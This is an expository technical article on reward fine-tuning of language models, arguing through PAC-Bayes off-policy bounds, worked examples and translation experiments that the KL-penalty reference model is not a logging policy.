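# Why the supervised fine-tuned reference model is not a logging policy in language model reward fine-tuning

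## The policies involved in reward fine-tuning, and what a logging policy is

Reward fine-tuning is a late stage in the training of many language models. A developer trains a second network, the reward model, to score responses as human or machine judges would, and then adjusts the language model so that its responses score higher. The reward model only approximates those judges, so developers usually subtract a penalty from the score that grows as the language model moves away from a frozen earlier version of itself, the reference model. The penalty is a Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how much one probability distribution differs from another.

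A similar penalty appears in off-policy learning, the branch of machine learning that improves a decision rule using records of what an earlier rule did. There the penalty keeps the new rule close to the logging policy, the rule that made the recorded decisions, and comes with a PAC-Bayes bound, a proven bound on true performance. The bound does not carry over to reward fine-tuning, because the reference model is not a logging policy. To see why, we first need to track which model wrote which text.

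### Learning from a log

In both fields, a policy is a rule that gives the probability of each action in each situation. The simplest setting with recorded data is the contextual bandit, which *Doubly Robust Policy Evaluation and Optimization* (Dudík, Erhan and colleagues, 2015) describes as a series of rounds. In each round, a context appears, the policy picks an action, and a reward arrives for that action only. For example, a website owner learns whether a visitor clicked on the advertisement shown, but not whether the visitor would have clicked on a different one. Similarly, a doctor sees only how a patient fared on the treatment given.

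*Bayesian Counterfactual Risk Minimization* (London and Sandler, 2018) describes each entry of such a log as a context x, an action a, a reward r, and a propensity p, which is the probability with which the logging policy chose that action. *Counterfactual Risk Minimization* (Swaminathan and Joachims, 2015) notes that this kind of data is biased, because it consists mostly of the logging policy's most probable actions, and incomplete, because the rewards that other actions would have earned are unknown.

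Recorded propensities make it possible to correct the bias by weighting the logged rewards. Each reward's importance weight is the new policy's probability of the logged action divided by the recorded propensity, and the estimate is the average of the weighted rewards over the log. Suppose a news portal showed article A on 800 visits and article B on 200, with propensities 0.8 and 0.2, and got 80 clicks on A and 40 on B. If the new policy would show each article half the time, each click on A counts 0.5/0.8 = 0.625 and each click on B counts 0.5/0.2 = 2.5. The estimate is therefore (50 + 100)/1,000, or 15 clicks per hundred visits. This is correct for articles with click rates of 10 and 20 percent, and calculating it doesn't require running the new policy or guessing any rewards.

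Small propensities make the estimate unreliable. One click on an action with propensity 0.001 can outweigh the rest of the log, and Swaminathan and Joachims note that the estimate's variance has no upper limit. Zero propensities are worse, because when the logging policy never takes some actions, it is easy to construct cases where learning stays suboptimal however long the log grows.

The alternative, which Dudík and colleagues call the direct method, is to fit a model of the reward to the log and use its predictions for every action, logged or not. This needs no propensities. But whoever fits the model does not yet know which policy it will be used to evaluate, so it may be accurate on actions that the new policy rarely takes and poor on those it takes often. Swaminathan and Joachims, citing earlier work, set aside the two-stage version (first regress, then optimize) because it generalizes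 badly. Dudík and colleagues favor an estimator that starts from the model's prediction and adds an importance-weighted correction wherever the log contains an actual reward. This estimator is right on average if either the reward model or the propensities are right.

### Reward fine-tuning in three steps

*Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (Ziegler, Stiennon et al., 2019) set out most of the method still in use for reward fine-tuning. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu et al., 2022) used a three-step version of it to turn OpenAI's GPT-3 into InstructGPT, a model that follows instructions.

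Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) comes first. Contractors wrote demonstrations of good answers, and OpenAI produced the SFT model by training GPT-3 to imitate them on about 13,000 prompts.

Next comes the reward model. Labelers ranked between four and nine responses to the same prompt, for some 33,000 prompts, and each ranking breaks down into pairs. The usual assumption about pairs is the Bradley–Terry model, in which the chance that a labeler prefers one response depends only on the difference between two rewards:

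P(y₁ preferred to y₂ | x) = σ( r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂) ), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)).

With equal rewards the choice is a coin toss, and with a gap of 1 the better response wins 73 percent of the time. Training adjusts r to make the average of

loss = −log σ( r(x, y_w) − r(x, y_l) )

as small as possible, where y_w is the winner of a pair and y_l the loser. Since only differences enter, the rewards for a given prompt can all shift by the same constant without consequence. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, prove that such a shift changes neither the predicted preferences nor the optimal policy in the last step. The average also runs only over responses that somebody compared. For every other response the score is whatever the network extrapolates.

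The third step is reinforcement learning, on about 31,000 prompts with no human labels. The language model writes a response, the reward model scores it, and the training algorithm raises the probability of responses that do well. Training maximizes the average, over prompts and over the model's own responses, of

r(x, y) − β log[ π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x) ].

Here π is the model in training, π_ref is the reference model (for InstructGPT, the SFT model) and β sets the strength of the penalty. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives the same objective and warns that a policy maximizing the learned reward alone may exploit the reward model's errors.

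The average of that log ratio over responses sampled from π is the KL divergence of π from π_ref, measured in nats when the logarithm is natural. Suppose a prompt has only two possible responses, A and B. The reference gives each a probability of 0.5, and the tuned policy gives 0.9 to A and 0.1 to B. The divergence is 0.9 × ln(0.9/0.5) + 0.1 × ln(0.1/0.5) = 0.529 − 0.161 = 0.368 nats. Inverting the ratio and averaging over samples from the reference gives 0.511 nats instead, so the order matters. A real language model has too many possible responses to sum over, so the divergence is estimated from samples. Lambert's textbook chapter *Regularization* shows this in code. The model in training generates a response, both models compute the log probability of its tokens, and the difference is the estimate.

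The policy that maximizes the objective has an exact form. Dividing the objective by −β turns it, up to a constant, into the KL divergence of π from the distribution

π_opt(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) exp( r(x, y)/β ) / Z(x),

where Z(x) makes the probabilities add up to one. A KL divergence is zero only when its two distributions coincide, so the maximum lies at π_opt: the reference, with each response's probability multiplied by exp(r/β) and the total rescaled. In the two-response example, let A score 1 and B score 0. Then β = 0.455 yields exactly the 0.9 and 0.1 above, and β = 0.1 pushes A to 0.99995. The result is the same whether or not A deserves its score.

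The multiplier can make a very rare response common. Suppose the reference model would give some response once in a hundred million samples, and the reward model scores it 2 and everything else 0. At β = 0.1, which Ziegler and colleagues used for news summaries, the multiplier exp(2/0.1) is about 485 million, so the optimal policy gives that response 83 percent of the time.

Some current recipes drop the KL penalty. The *GLM-5* report (2026) describes removing it from the language model's reasoning training "to accelerate RL improvement". In *Lecture 10*, Lambert reports the same for many recipes whose reward comes from a checking program, which he considers much less prone to exploitation than a reward model. According to Lambert, a penalty toward a reference is still the usual choice in 2026 when the reward is learned. The comparison with a logging policy is relevant to those cases.

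### Four policies that are easy to confuse

| Policy | What it generates | Its probabilities |
|---|---|---|
| Comparison sources, μ | The responses that labelers compared | Usually absent from the dataset |
| Reference model, π_ref | Nothing during reinforcement learning | Computed for each new response, to obtain the penalty |
| Rollout policy, π_old | The responses in the current training batch | Recorded at sampling, or recomputed afterwards |
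| Current policy, π | Nothing until its weights become the next π_old | Computed at every training step |

μ and π_ref can coincide. In the offline version of the experiments by Ziegler and colleagues, labelers judged samples from the original language model only, and the penalty pulled toward that same model. Rafailov and colleagues make this the general outline of their method: sample two completions from π_ref, then ask people which is better. They add that practitioners would rather reuse public datasets, and that the model behind such a dataset may be unavailable. In that case they fit a reference to the preferred completions. That is a sensible starting point for training, but anyone trying to recover the policy that wrote the data would have to fit the losing completions too.

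Ouyang and colleagues write that most of InstructGPT's comparisons came from supervised models, but some came from models that had already gone through reinforcement learning. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues, 2020) also included summaries written by people. In *Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (2023), the reference could be the policy that generated the preference data or simply a policy known to be safe, and only the first resembles a logging policy. Theoretical work makes the reference policy even harder to distinguish from a logging policy because it uses bandit terms. *Sharp Analysis for KL-Regularized Contextual Bandits and RLHF* (2024) and *Greedy Sampling Is Provably Efficient for RLHF* (2025) both treat reward fine-tuning as a contextual bandit with a KL term and take the SFT model as the reference.

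Even where μ and π_ref are the same model, the records differ from a bandit log. Each entry in the dataset of Ziegler and colleagues holds a prompt, four responses and the labeler's choice, but no propensity. The loss that trains the reward model also has no term for propensities.

π_ref and π_old play different parts as well, although a KL penalty can point at either. The experiments in *Target Policy Optimization* (2026) that train models from scratch have no SFT model to serve as a reference, so their baseline algorithm carries a penalty toward the rollout policy instead. Its purpose is to stop the policy from drifting away from the batch of responses it is learning from while it takes several steps on that batch. A reference model stays frozen for a whole run or a long stretch of it; the rollout policy changes with each batch.

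π_old and π start each batch with identical weights and separate as training proceeds. Here, at last, somebody keeps propensities. According to *Diagnosing Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning via a Zero-Mismatch Reference* (2026), the software that generates responses either passes its token probabilities on to the training software, or the training software recomputes them. The two do not quite agree even with the same weights. The average gap is small, but on extreme tokens the log probabilities differ by nearly 1. Because of this mismatch, *Rethinking Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026) classes nominally fresh responses as off-policy data, and training code reweights them by ratios of the two sets of probabilities.

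π_old best fits the definition of a logging policy because it generated the responses, its probabilities are available, and each response received a reward. However, that reward is a score from the reward model. Reweighting the rollouts can correct an estimate of the average score, but not errors in the scores themselves.

### Where the missing rewards went

A bandit log records rewards only for the actions taken. The reinforcement learning step isn't missing rewards in this way, because the reward model can score any response. Ouyang and colleagues call their setup a "bandit environment", which is accurate in that the model receives a prompt, responds, and gets a reward. The missing data are in the reward model's training, where labelers saw and compared only some responses. In the terms of Dudík and colleagues, reward fine-tuning is a direct method and has that method's weakness. Staying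 close to a policy protects against this weakness only to the extent that the policy resembles μ, the source of the responses the labelers saw.

The labelers saw only a tiny fraction of the possible responses. Ziegler and colleagues used a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens and continuations of 24 tokens, which allows about 10^113 different responses, whereas Dudík and colleagues assume a finite and "typically not too large" set of actions. For their style tasks, Ziegler and colleagues collected 5,000 comparisons of four continuations each, or 20,000 texts in all. Nearly every score in the reinforcement learning step was therefore an extrapolation, but it worked well enough that people preferred the tuned model to the original at least 86 percent of the time. Reward models can generalize well, but they lack the kind of guarantee that a bandit log with known propensities can supply.

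Five differences between a reference model and a logging policy stand in the way of such a guarantee:

1. A logging policy chose every action in its log, while the compared responses may come from a mixture in which the reference has a large share, a small one or none.
2. A bandit log can record the propensity of each action, while a comparison dataset usually holds only prompts, responses and choices, which leaves nothing to compute importance weights from.
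3. The rewards in a log are outcomes that somebody observed, while reinforcement learning against a reward model optimizes predictions.
4. Off-policy estimates fail when the ratio of new to old probabilities becomes very large, while a KL penalty averages the logarithm of that ratio and can stay moderate when a few responses have enormous ratios.
5. A log is fixed before learning begins, while reward fine-tuning keeps generating new responses from a policy that moves, and measures its penalty on those.

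## The theorem that justifies staying close to a logging policy

The original argument for staying close to a logging policy was about variance. Importance-weighted estimates are noisier for policies that differ more from the logging policy, so the best estimate may be high only by chance. Swaminathan and Joachims proposed choosing the policy with the best guaranteed performance instead.

Their guarantee concerns the risk R(π), which is one minus the average reward that π would earn if rewards lie between 0 and 1. In the simplified form that London and Sandler give it, with constants left out, the bound for every policy π in a class Π is

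R(π) ≤ R̂(π) + O( √( V̂(π) C(Π) / n ) + C(Π)/n ).

R̂(π) is the risk estimated from a log of n entries, V̂(π) is the sample variance of the weighted rewards, and C(Π) measures how large the policy class Π is. Training minimizes R̂(π) + λ√(V̂(π)/n), where the developer sets λ. The logging policy appears in this objective only through the weights on the rewards.

A new policy can reduce the variance by staying close to the logging policy, but it can also reduce it to zero by avoiding every logged action. Swaminathan and Joachims point out that if losses are positive, such a policy gets an estimated loss of zero, the best possible score. They shift losses to the range from −1 to 0, which makes zero the worst score. London and Sandler get the same protection by subtracting rewards from one. Their main change is to replace the variance with a KL divergence from a policy chosen in advance.

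### Truncated weights

The importance-weighted estimate from the news portal example is known as inverse propensity scoring. Written as a risk, it is

R̂(π) = 1 − (1/n) Σ rᵢ π(aᵢ|xᵢ) / pᵢ.

Its average over possible logs equals the true risk if the logging policy has full support, meaning that it gives every action some probability in every context. To keep tiny propensities from producing enormous weights, London and Sandler put a floor τ under them:

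R̂_τ(π) = 1 − (1/n) Σ rᵢ π(aᵢ|xᵢ) / max(pᵢ, τ).

No weight can now exceed 1/τ. The larger denominator biases the estimate in a safe direction. It lowers the estimated reward, so the estimated risk is on average at least as high as the true risk.

Suppose the logging policy takes action B 5 percent of the time, B earns 0.8 on average, and a new policy always takes B. The new policy's true risk is 0.2. With τ = 0.1, its average estimated reward is 0.05 × 0.8/0.1 = 0.4, so its estimated risk is 0.6. Truncation halves B's estimated reward. A learner may therefore overlook B, but an inflated estimate won't lead it to adopt B. This depends on rewards being nonnegative, because shrinking the weight on a penalty would make a bad action look better.

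### The statement

The theorem treats a policy as a lottery over deterministic rules. A rule h assigns one action to each context. The policy draws a rule from a distribution Q and takes the action that the rule prescribes, so

π_Q(a|x) = the probability, under Q, that h(x) = a.

Ordinary policies fit this description. Sampling from a softmax policy, which turns scores into probabilities, is equivalent to adding random Gumbel noise to each score and taking the action with the highest total.

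PAC-Bayes theory compares Q, called the posterior, with a distribution P over the same rules, called the prior. The prior must not depend on the data. A finite set of rules shows why, and where the KL divergence comes from. Before seeing any data, give each rule h a weight P(h), with the weights adding up to one, and allow its error margin to fail with probability δP(h). The chance that at least one margin fails is then at most δ, and each margin grows with ln(1/P(h)). If the learner picks a single rule h, KL(Q‖P) equals ln(1/P(h)). Someone who chose P after seeing the data could put all the weight on the rule that happened to do best on that data, and the KL term would be zero.

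Theorem 1 of London and Sandler fixes τ, δ and P in advance. With probability at least 1 − δ over the draw of the log, the following holds for all posteriors Q at once:

R(π_Q) ≤ R̂_τ(π_Q) + √( 2 (R̂_τ(π_Q) − 1 + 1/τ) C / (τ(n − 1)) ) + 2C / (τ(n − 1)),

where C = KL(Q‖P) + ln(n/δ).

Because the bound holds for all the policies at once, it still covers the one a learner ends up with after searching through any number of them on the same log.

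### The proof

The proof adapts an existing PAC-Bayes bound by David McAllester, which applies to any loss between 0 and 1. If L̂ is the average loss on n independent examples and L is the true average, then for all Q at once

L(Q) ≤ L̂(Q) + √( 2 L̂(Q) C / (n − 1) ) + 2C/(n − 1).

Truncated rewards can be as large as 1/τ, so they don't fit. London and Sandler multiply them by τ and define, for a rule h and a log entry (x, a, p, r),

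L_τ = 1 − τ r · 1{h(x) = a} / max(p, τ),

where 1{h(x) = a} equals 1 if the rule would have taken the logged action and 0 otherwise. Since r and τ/max(p, τ) are both at most 1, the loss stays between 0 and 1.

Averaging over rules drawn from Q turns the indicator into π_Q(a|x). On the log, this gives an exact identity:

L̂_τ(Q) = 1 − τ(1 − R̂_τ(π_Q)).

For the true averages there is an inequality instead, because truncation understates reward:

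L_τ(Q) ≥ 1 − τ(1 − R(π_Q)).

Subtracting one line from the other gives

τ ( R(π_Q) − R̂_τ(π_Q) ) ≤ L_τ(Q) − L̂_τ(Q).

McAllester's bound limits the right-hand side. Dividing by τ and substituting the identity for L̂_τ gives the theorem.

The averaging step also explains why the truncation puts a floor under p alone, which keeps the estimate linear in the policy. Swaminathan and Joachims instead cap the whole ratio π(a|x)/p. This puts the new policy inside a minimum, and an average of minimums differs from the minimum of an average.

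### How large the guarantee is

Suppose a log has n = 1,000,000 entries, with τ = 0.1, δ = 0.05, KL(Q‖P) = 5 and an estimated risk of 0.5. Then ln(n/δ) = 16.81 and C = 5 + 16.81 = 21.81. The square-root term is 0.0644 and the last term is 0.0004. With 95 percent confidence, the true risk is at most 0.565, so the policy earns at least 0.435 per round in real reward.

The KL term contributes little to this gap of 0.065. The gap would still be 0.057 with KL = 0, and it would be 0.151 with KL = 100. The floor matters far more. Lowering it to τ = 0.01, with everything else the same, raises the gap to 0.66 and the guaranteed risk above 1, which makes the guarantee vacuous. For small τ, the gap is roughly proportional to 1/τ and shrinks with the square root of n, so keeping the same gap with a floor ten times lower requires about a hundred times as much data.

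These figures assume that τ was chosen before anyone looked at the log. A second theorem by London and Sandler lets τ depend on the log, so it can be set at, say, the tenth percentile of the recorded propensities. Using this theorem raises the gap in the example from 0.065 to about 0.14.

### The prior can be the logging policy but need not be

A logging policy exists before its log does, so it is a valid prior. The KL term then penalizes moving away from the logging policy, which resembles reward fine-tuning. However, the proof requires only that the prior P be fixed beforehand, so a uniform policy or one that never collected any data would also be valid.

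Aouali (2026), in *On-Policy and Off-Policy Learning for Large Action Spaces*, says of a related bound that using the logging policy as the prior is "just a choice", and gives an example where the two differ. The logging policy is uniform over K actions, while the prior is a Gaussian distribution over policy parameters with mean μ₀. If the best policy comes from a similar Gaussian with mean μ\* and the weights are not smoothed, coming within ε of that policy's performance requires on the order of ((‖μ\* − μ₀‖² + K²)/ε)² log entries. A prior near the best policy therefore reduces the data needed, whichever policy collected the log.

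The logging policy thus has two separate roles in the theorem. It must supply the propensities in the denominators, and it may also supply the prior, though many other policies would work there. A supervised fine-tuned model can serve as the prior if it was finished before the data used in the bound were collected, but it can't provide propensities for responses that other models wrote.

This limit also appears in a PAC-Bayes analysis of reward fine-tuning. Tang, Chen and He (2026), in *Generalisation of RLHF under Reward Shift and Clipped KL Regularisation*, split the error of the training objective into three parts. The PAC-Bayes divergence between prior and posterior appears only in the first, which comes from having finitely many prompts and rollouts. The second comes from clipping the estimated KL penalty. The third, which more rollouts do not reduce, is the reward model's typical error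 on its training data multiplied by a coefficient that grows as the policy's responses move away from those data.

### Does the logging policy make a good prior?

To get a practical method from the theorem, London and Sandler use Gaussian distributions over the parameters of a softmax policy. The prior has mean μ₀, the logging policy's parameters, and variance σ₀². The posterior has a learned mean μ and variance σ² ≤ σ₀². With d parameters,

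KL(Q‖P) ≤ ‖μ − μ₀‖² / (2σ₀²) + (d/2) ln(σ₀²/σ²).

The resulting method adds λ‖μ − μ₀‖² to the estimated risk, which pulls the parameters toward those of the logging policy, whereas the usual L2 penalty pulls them toward zero. In theory, λ is 1/(σ₀²τ(n − 1)), which shrinks as the log grows, as a penalty against sampling error should. The β in reward fine-tuning does not depend on the amount of data in this way.

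London and Sandler tested the penalty on two image collections, Fashion-MNIST with 10 categories and CIFAR-100 with 100. They trained a logging policy on 1,000 labeled images, used it to guess one label for each remaining training image, and recorded the guess, its propensity and a reward of 1 or 0. The later training used only these records. The table gives the average reward on test images over ten repetitions.

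| Method | Fashion-MNIST | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|
| Logging policy | 0.512 | 0.377 |
| Weighted rewards, L2 penalty | 0.778 | 0.348 |
| Weighted rewards, variance penalty | 0.806 | 0.334 |
| Weighted rewards, pull toward the logging policy | 0.796 | 0.555 |
| Log-likelihood variant, pull toward the logging policy | 0.798 | 0.614 |

On Fashion-MNIST, penalizing variance and regularizing toward the logging policy worked about equally well, with no statistically significant difference. On CIFAR-100, the learned policy did much better than the logging policy with this regularization and worse than the logging policy without it.

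In further runs, this benefit depended on the quality of the logging policy. The advantage over the L2 penalty disappeared as London and Sandler made the logging policy more uniform, and pulling the learned policy toward it did harm when they made it worse than uniform. The bound is valid in all of these cases, so its validity is not a reason to prefer the logging policy as a center.

The experiments are evidence for the penalty but not for the guarantee. They used τ = 0.01 and, on Fashion-MNIST, 59,000 log entries. With δ = 0.05 and an estimated risk of 0.2, the theorem's gap is about 2.2 even when the KL is zero, which is more than twice the range of the true risk.

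In a last experiment, London and Sandler treated the logging policy as unknown. They estimated its parameters from the logged actions, ignoring the rewards, and penalized the learned policy for moving away from the estimate. On Fashion-MNIST the average reward was 0.795, against 0.796 with the true parameters. They also prove a version of the theorem for this case. But they still divided by the recorded propensities throughout, and they give no guarantee for replacing those with estimates. Similarly, fitting a reference model to a dataset's preferred completions provides a policy to stay close to, but it doesn't provide the logging propensities.

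The practical case for staying close to the logging policy is weaker when the action set is very large. *Off-Policy Learning in Large Action Spaces* (2025) compared several penalized objectives, including London and Sandler's, with an unpenalized log-likelihood objective. None of the penalized objectives beat it at any penalty strength. The paper's explanation is that these penalties address statistical uncertainty, while the obstacle with so many actions is that weighted-reward objectives are hard to optimize.

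### Two different KL divergences

The KL in the theorem compares distributions over rules, each of which assigns an action to every context. Language model training instead penalizes the KL between two distributions over responses to a given prompt, averaged over prompts. The KL between actions is never larger than the KL between rules, and can be far smaller, because the action in a given context is only one part of what a rule specifies.

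Suppose there are 1,000 contexts and two actions, A and B. The prior and the posterior each pick an action independently in every context, but the prior picks A with probability 0.5 and the posterior picks it with probability 0.9. The divergence is 0.368 nats in any single context, as in the two-response example earlier, and 1,000 times that, or 368 nats, over whole rules.

A different prior produces the same action probabilities with a divergence over rules of only 0.368 nats. It puts half its weight on the rule "always A" and half on "always B", and the posterior shifts these weights to 0.9 and 0.1. However, any posterior over these two rules must give the same action probabilities in every context. The divergence over rules reflects how freely the learner can adapt to individual contexts, which the divergence over actions does not measure.

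Substituting one for the other makes the theorem false. Suppose a million different visitors each see A or B with equal probability and click half the time, whichever appears. A learner then uses the log to build a policy that gives the action each visitor saw a probability of 0.9 if the visitor clicked and 0.1 if not. Each logged visitor's action probabilities have moved by only 0.368 nats. The true reward is still 0.5, but the estimated reward is 0.9, because half of the visits produced clicks and each click has a weight of 0.9/0.5 = 1.8.

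The estimate is therefore off by 0.4. With τ = 0.5 and the KL between actions, 0.368, the formula would give a margin below 0.01, because that KL is small even though the policy has memorized noise. With the divergence over rules, which is about 368,000 nats for a prior that chooses separately for each visitor, the margin is well above 1, so the theorem correctly guarantees nothing.

Aminian, Behnamnia and colleagues (2024), in *Semi-supervised Batch Learning From Logged Data*, do have a bound that uses the divergence between actions. Let M be the smaller of KL(π‖π₀) and KL(π₀‖π), where π₀ is the logging policy. With probability at least 1 − δ,

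R(π) ≤ R̂_τ(π) + 2 ln(1/δ)/(3τn) + √( (√(2M)/τ + 2) ln(1/δ) / n ).

For n = 1,000,000, τ = 0.1, M = 5 and δ = 0.05, the margin is about 0.010, roughly a sixth of 0.065. However, the proof applies Bernstein's inequality, a standard limit on the error of an average, to a single policy. The bound therefore covers a policy chosen without looking at the log, or one trained on half of a log and tested on the other half. The example of the million visitors shows that it can't cover the policy that did best on the same log. When Aminian and colleagues compare their result with London and Sandler's, they treat the two divergences as interchangeable if the prior is the logging policy, but the two bounds are not comparable in that way.

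The same paper proves two facts about the KL divergence between two policies' action distributions, neither of which requires logged data. The first is that if rewards span a range of 1, the policies' true risks differ by at most √(KL/2). This holds for any two policies, so it also applies when one is a reference model, but above 2 nats the bound exceeds 1, the largest difference possible, and rules nothing out. The second is that if every reward has size 1, the variance of untruncated weighted rewards is at least e^KL − 1. This is 147 at 5 nats and about 22,000 at 10, so estimates can be useless even when the KL looks moderate.

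Aminian and colleagues minimize an estimated risk plus λ times a KL divergence from the logging policy, which is the closest objective in this literature to that of reward fine-tuning. They tried both directions of the divergence, and KL(π‖π₀), the direction used in language model training, usually performed worse. On CIFAR-10, with a flattened logging policy and rewards for 20 percent of the log, it reached 48 percent accuracy, compared with 69 percent for a penalty derived from the reverse direction and 43 percent for the logging policy itself. They attribute this to KL(π‖π₀) ruling out any action the logging policy never takes, even the best one.

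Recent papers on fine-tuning use different divergences in their PAC-Bayes bounds. *Bilevel Optimization of Synthetic Trajectories for Multi-Turn LLM Fine-Tuning* (2026) uses a prior over whole policies, centered on the pretrained model and fixed before the training sample is drawn, as the theory requires. *Rethinking Reinforcement Fine-Tuning in LVLM* (2026), which concerns models that handle images as well as text, uses the reference policy as the prior and the trained policy as the posterior, then splits the KL divergence between them into contributions from successive segments of generated text. This KL compares distributions over actions, whereas the one in the theorem compares distributions over policies.

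### Later bounds reduce the dependence on 1/τ

Since 2019, researchers have kept the PAC-Bayes structure and looked for less drastic ways to handle small propensities. *PAC-Bayesian Offline Contextual Bandits With Guarantees* (Sakhi, Alquier and Chopin, 2022) derives tighter bounds that still scale with 1/τ. *Importance-Weighted Offline Learning Done Right* (Gabbianelli, Neu and Papini, 2023) studies an estimator that adds a small constant to every propensity. Aouali raises the propensity to a power α between 0 and 1 and proves a bound with no factor of 1/τ. At α = 1, which restores the ordinary weights, the bound depends on the average of 1/propensity over the actions that the new policy would take. This average is 10 for a uniform logging policy with ten actions, and it becomes very large only if the new policy often takes actions that the log seldom contains.

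In Aouali's image experiments, policies trained on this bound reached the highest reward even when the logging policy was mediocre, while those trained on the earlier bounds did so only when it was good. A later comparison in the thesis kept the form of the bound fixed and varied how the weights were softened. A floor, an added constant and a power all gave similar results, so the form of the bound seems to matter more than the kind of softening.

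*Sequential Off-Policy Learning with Logarithmic Smoothing* (Haddouche and Sakhi, 2025) uses a logarithm to reduce large weights. Suppose the new policy always takes an action whose propensity p was one in a million, and the action earned a reward of 1. Its ordinary weighted reward is 1,000,000. With a smoothing parameter λ = 0.001, the smoothed value is (1/λ) ln(1 + λ/p), or about 6,900. The added penalty is (KL(Q‖P) + ln(1/δ))/(λn), which is 0.008 for the million-entry log with a KL of 5, although the smoothed estimate is already pessimistic.

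They also drop the requirement of a single fixed logging policy. A company can deploy a policy, collect data, retrain on everything gathered so far and deploy again, and the bound holds at every stage. The starting policy serves as the prior. The bound still requires a record, for every action, of the probability assigned to it by the policy deployed at the time.

### The conditions

Besides a prior that predates the log, which a reference model can often supply, London and Sandler's theorem relies on five conditions.

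| Condition | Its role | What happens without it |
|---|---|---|
| Recorded propensities | They are the denominators of the estimate | Nothing corrects for which actions the log favors, and guessed propensities carry no guarantee |
| Full support | It makes the untruncated estimate right on average | The truncated bound survives, but actions that never appear count as earning nothing, so learning can't discover them |
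| Observed rewards between 0 and 1 | They keep the rescaled loss in range and tie the bound to real outcomes | With predicted rewards, the bound limits predicted risk only |
| Independent draws from one fixed policy | McAllester's bound assumes them | A sequence of policies needs a different proof, such as Haddouche and Sakhi's, and still needs every propensity |
| A modest 1/τ | The last step of the proof divides by τ | The gap soon exceeds 1, as it does when actions are whole texts with minute propensities |

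## Language systems that learned from their own logs

Some text-generating systems are logging policies in the exact sense. A deployed system wrote the texts, users reacted to them, and developers trained a new system on the record. If bounds from off-policy learning work for language at all, they should work here. In practice, developers run into one of two problems. Either the deployed system always outputs its most probable text, so the log contains no alternatives, or it samples, and each complete text has a tiny propensity.

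### Translation services log one translation per sentence

Commercial translation services avoid experimenting on their users, so they show only the model's most probable translation. That translation has a propensity of 1, and every alternative has a propensity of 0. In *Counterfactual Learning from Bandit Feedback under Deterministic Logging*, Lawrence, Sokolov and Riezler (2017) asked whether a new system can still learn from such a log. Earlier theory suggested that it could not, because the theory required a logging policy that explores enough of the alternatives.

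With every propensity equal to 1, the importance-weighted estimate of average reward becomes

V̂(π) = (1/n) Σ rᵢ π(yᵢ|xᵢ),

where xᵢ is a source sentence, yᵢ its logged translation and rᵢ a reward between 0 and 1. Maximizing this works badly. Each source sentence has its own probability to hand out, so a policy can raise all the logged translations at once, including the poor ones. Lawrence, Gajane and Riezler (2017), in *Counterfactual Learning for Machine Translation*, prove that if all the rewards are positive, the estimate peaks when every logged translation has probability 1. That policy is a copy of the old system.

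London and Sandler's bound is valid and tight for this log. Since all the propensities are 1, the floor τ can also be 1, and in the earlier example with a million entries the gap shrinks from 0.065 to about 0.005. But the estimate counts any translation outside the log as having zero reward. When the logging policy is the prior, it also has the best guarantee, so a learner that minimizes the bound keeps the logging policy unchanged.

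### Two repairs

The first repair divides by the total probability that the policy gives to the logged translations:

V̂_R(π) = Σ rᵢ π(yᵢ|xᵢ) / Σ π(yᵢ|xᵢ).

Raising the probability of a poor translation now lowers the average. Statisticians call such a denominator a multiplicative control variate, a correlated quantity that cancels part of the estimate's noise.

This objective also has a bad maximum. Take three logged translations with rewards of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.2. If all have probability 1, the objective's value is 0.63. Cutting the third's probability to zero raises the value to 0.85, and cutting the second's as well raises it to 0.9, even if the first has a probability of only 0.01. In their follow-up, Lawrence and colleagues prove that the objective is at its maximum whenever at least one top-scoring entry has a positive probability and every lower-scoring entry has a probability of zero.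 In this example, the decent translation worth 0.8 is lost and the objective doesn't control what replaces it, so the new system may be worse than the one that produced the log. Stopping training at the best validation score limits the damage. Both proofs also cover logs of sampled translations with recorded propensities, so exploration alone doesn't solve the problem.

The second repair adds a reward model fitted to the log, as in the doubly robust estimator of Dudík and colleagues. Lawrence and colleagues also multiply the predictions by c = Cov(r, r̂)/Var(r̂), where r̂ is the predicted reward, to minimize the variance. The estimate now includes predicted rewards for unlogged translations, but because their propensities are zero, nothing corrects the reward model's errors on them.

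They tested this in simulation. A German–English system translated 122,000 sentences from TED talks, and a French–English system translated 30,000 from news articles. Neither system had trained on its target domain. The log contained the most probable translation of each sentence and a reward that simulated a user's rating. The reward came from BLEU, which scores how closely a translation's word sequences match a human reference, from 0 to 100. The table gives BLEU on test sentences.

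| System | TED talks | News |
|---|---|---|
| Starting system, which wrote the log | 22.76 | 25.27 |
| Reweighting only | 23.43 | 26.21 |
| Reweighting and reward model | 24.17 | 26.32 |
| The same, with the factor c | 24.78 | 26.40 |
| System tuned on human references | 25.58 | 28.08 |

On TED talks, the best method gained 2 BLEU points, while training on human references gained fewer than 3. Two thirds of the best method's gain came from adding the reward model, even though that model's predictions for single TED sentences were off by 15 BLEU points on average.

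Sampling the logged translations instead, with known propensities, made little difference. The best gain on TED talks was 2.09 points. Lawrence and colleagues suggest that the variety of source sentences provides the exploration. The same phrase is translated differently in different sentences, so a large log contains many alternative phrase translations even though the system never chooses a whole translation at random. A theory that treats each complete translation as a separate action can't account for this effect.

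The sampled logs also allowed a test of policy evaluation, which is closer to what a bound requires. From 10,000 sampled translations, the reweighted estimate overstated the BLEU of the reference-tuned system by 4.00 points on TED talks and understated it by 7.78 on news. The best doubly robust estimate was off by 6.07 points on TED talks and 0.95 on news. The systems differ by less than 3 points, so most of these estimates were too inaccurate to rank them or to measure the improvement that came from learning from the logs.

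### Feedback from real users

Reweighting over a whole log is awkward for neural networks, which train on small batches. In *Improving a Neural Semantic Parser by Counterfactual Learning from Human Bandit Feedback*, Lawrence and Riezler (2018) compute the denominator for the reweighting over the full log with slightly outdated parameters and refresh it periodically. Their system turns questions about OpenStreetMap, a public geographic database, into database queries. Few people can grade a query, so the interface breaks it into plain statements, such as which town it searches, and a person marks each as right or wrong. Marking took an average of 16.4 seconds per query and gave individual tokens their own rewards. Learning from this feedback significantly improved the parser, and learning from a larger simulated log raised its F1 score, a measure of answer accuracy, by 7.45%.

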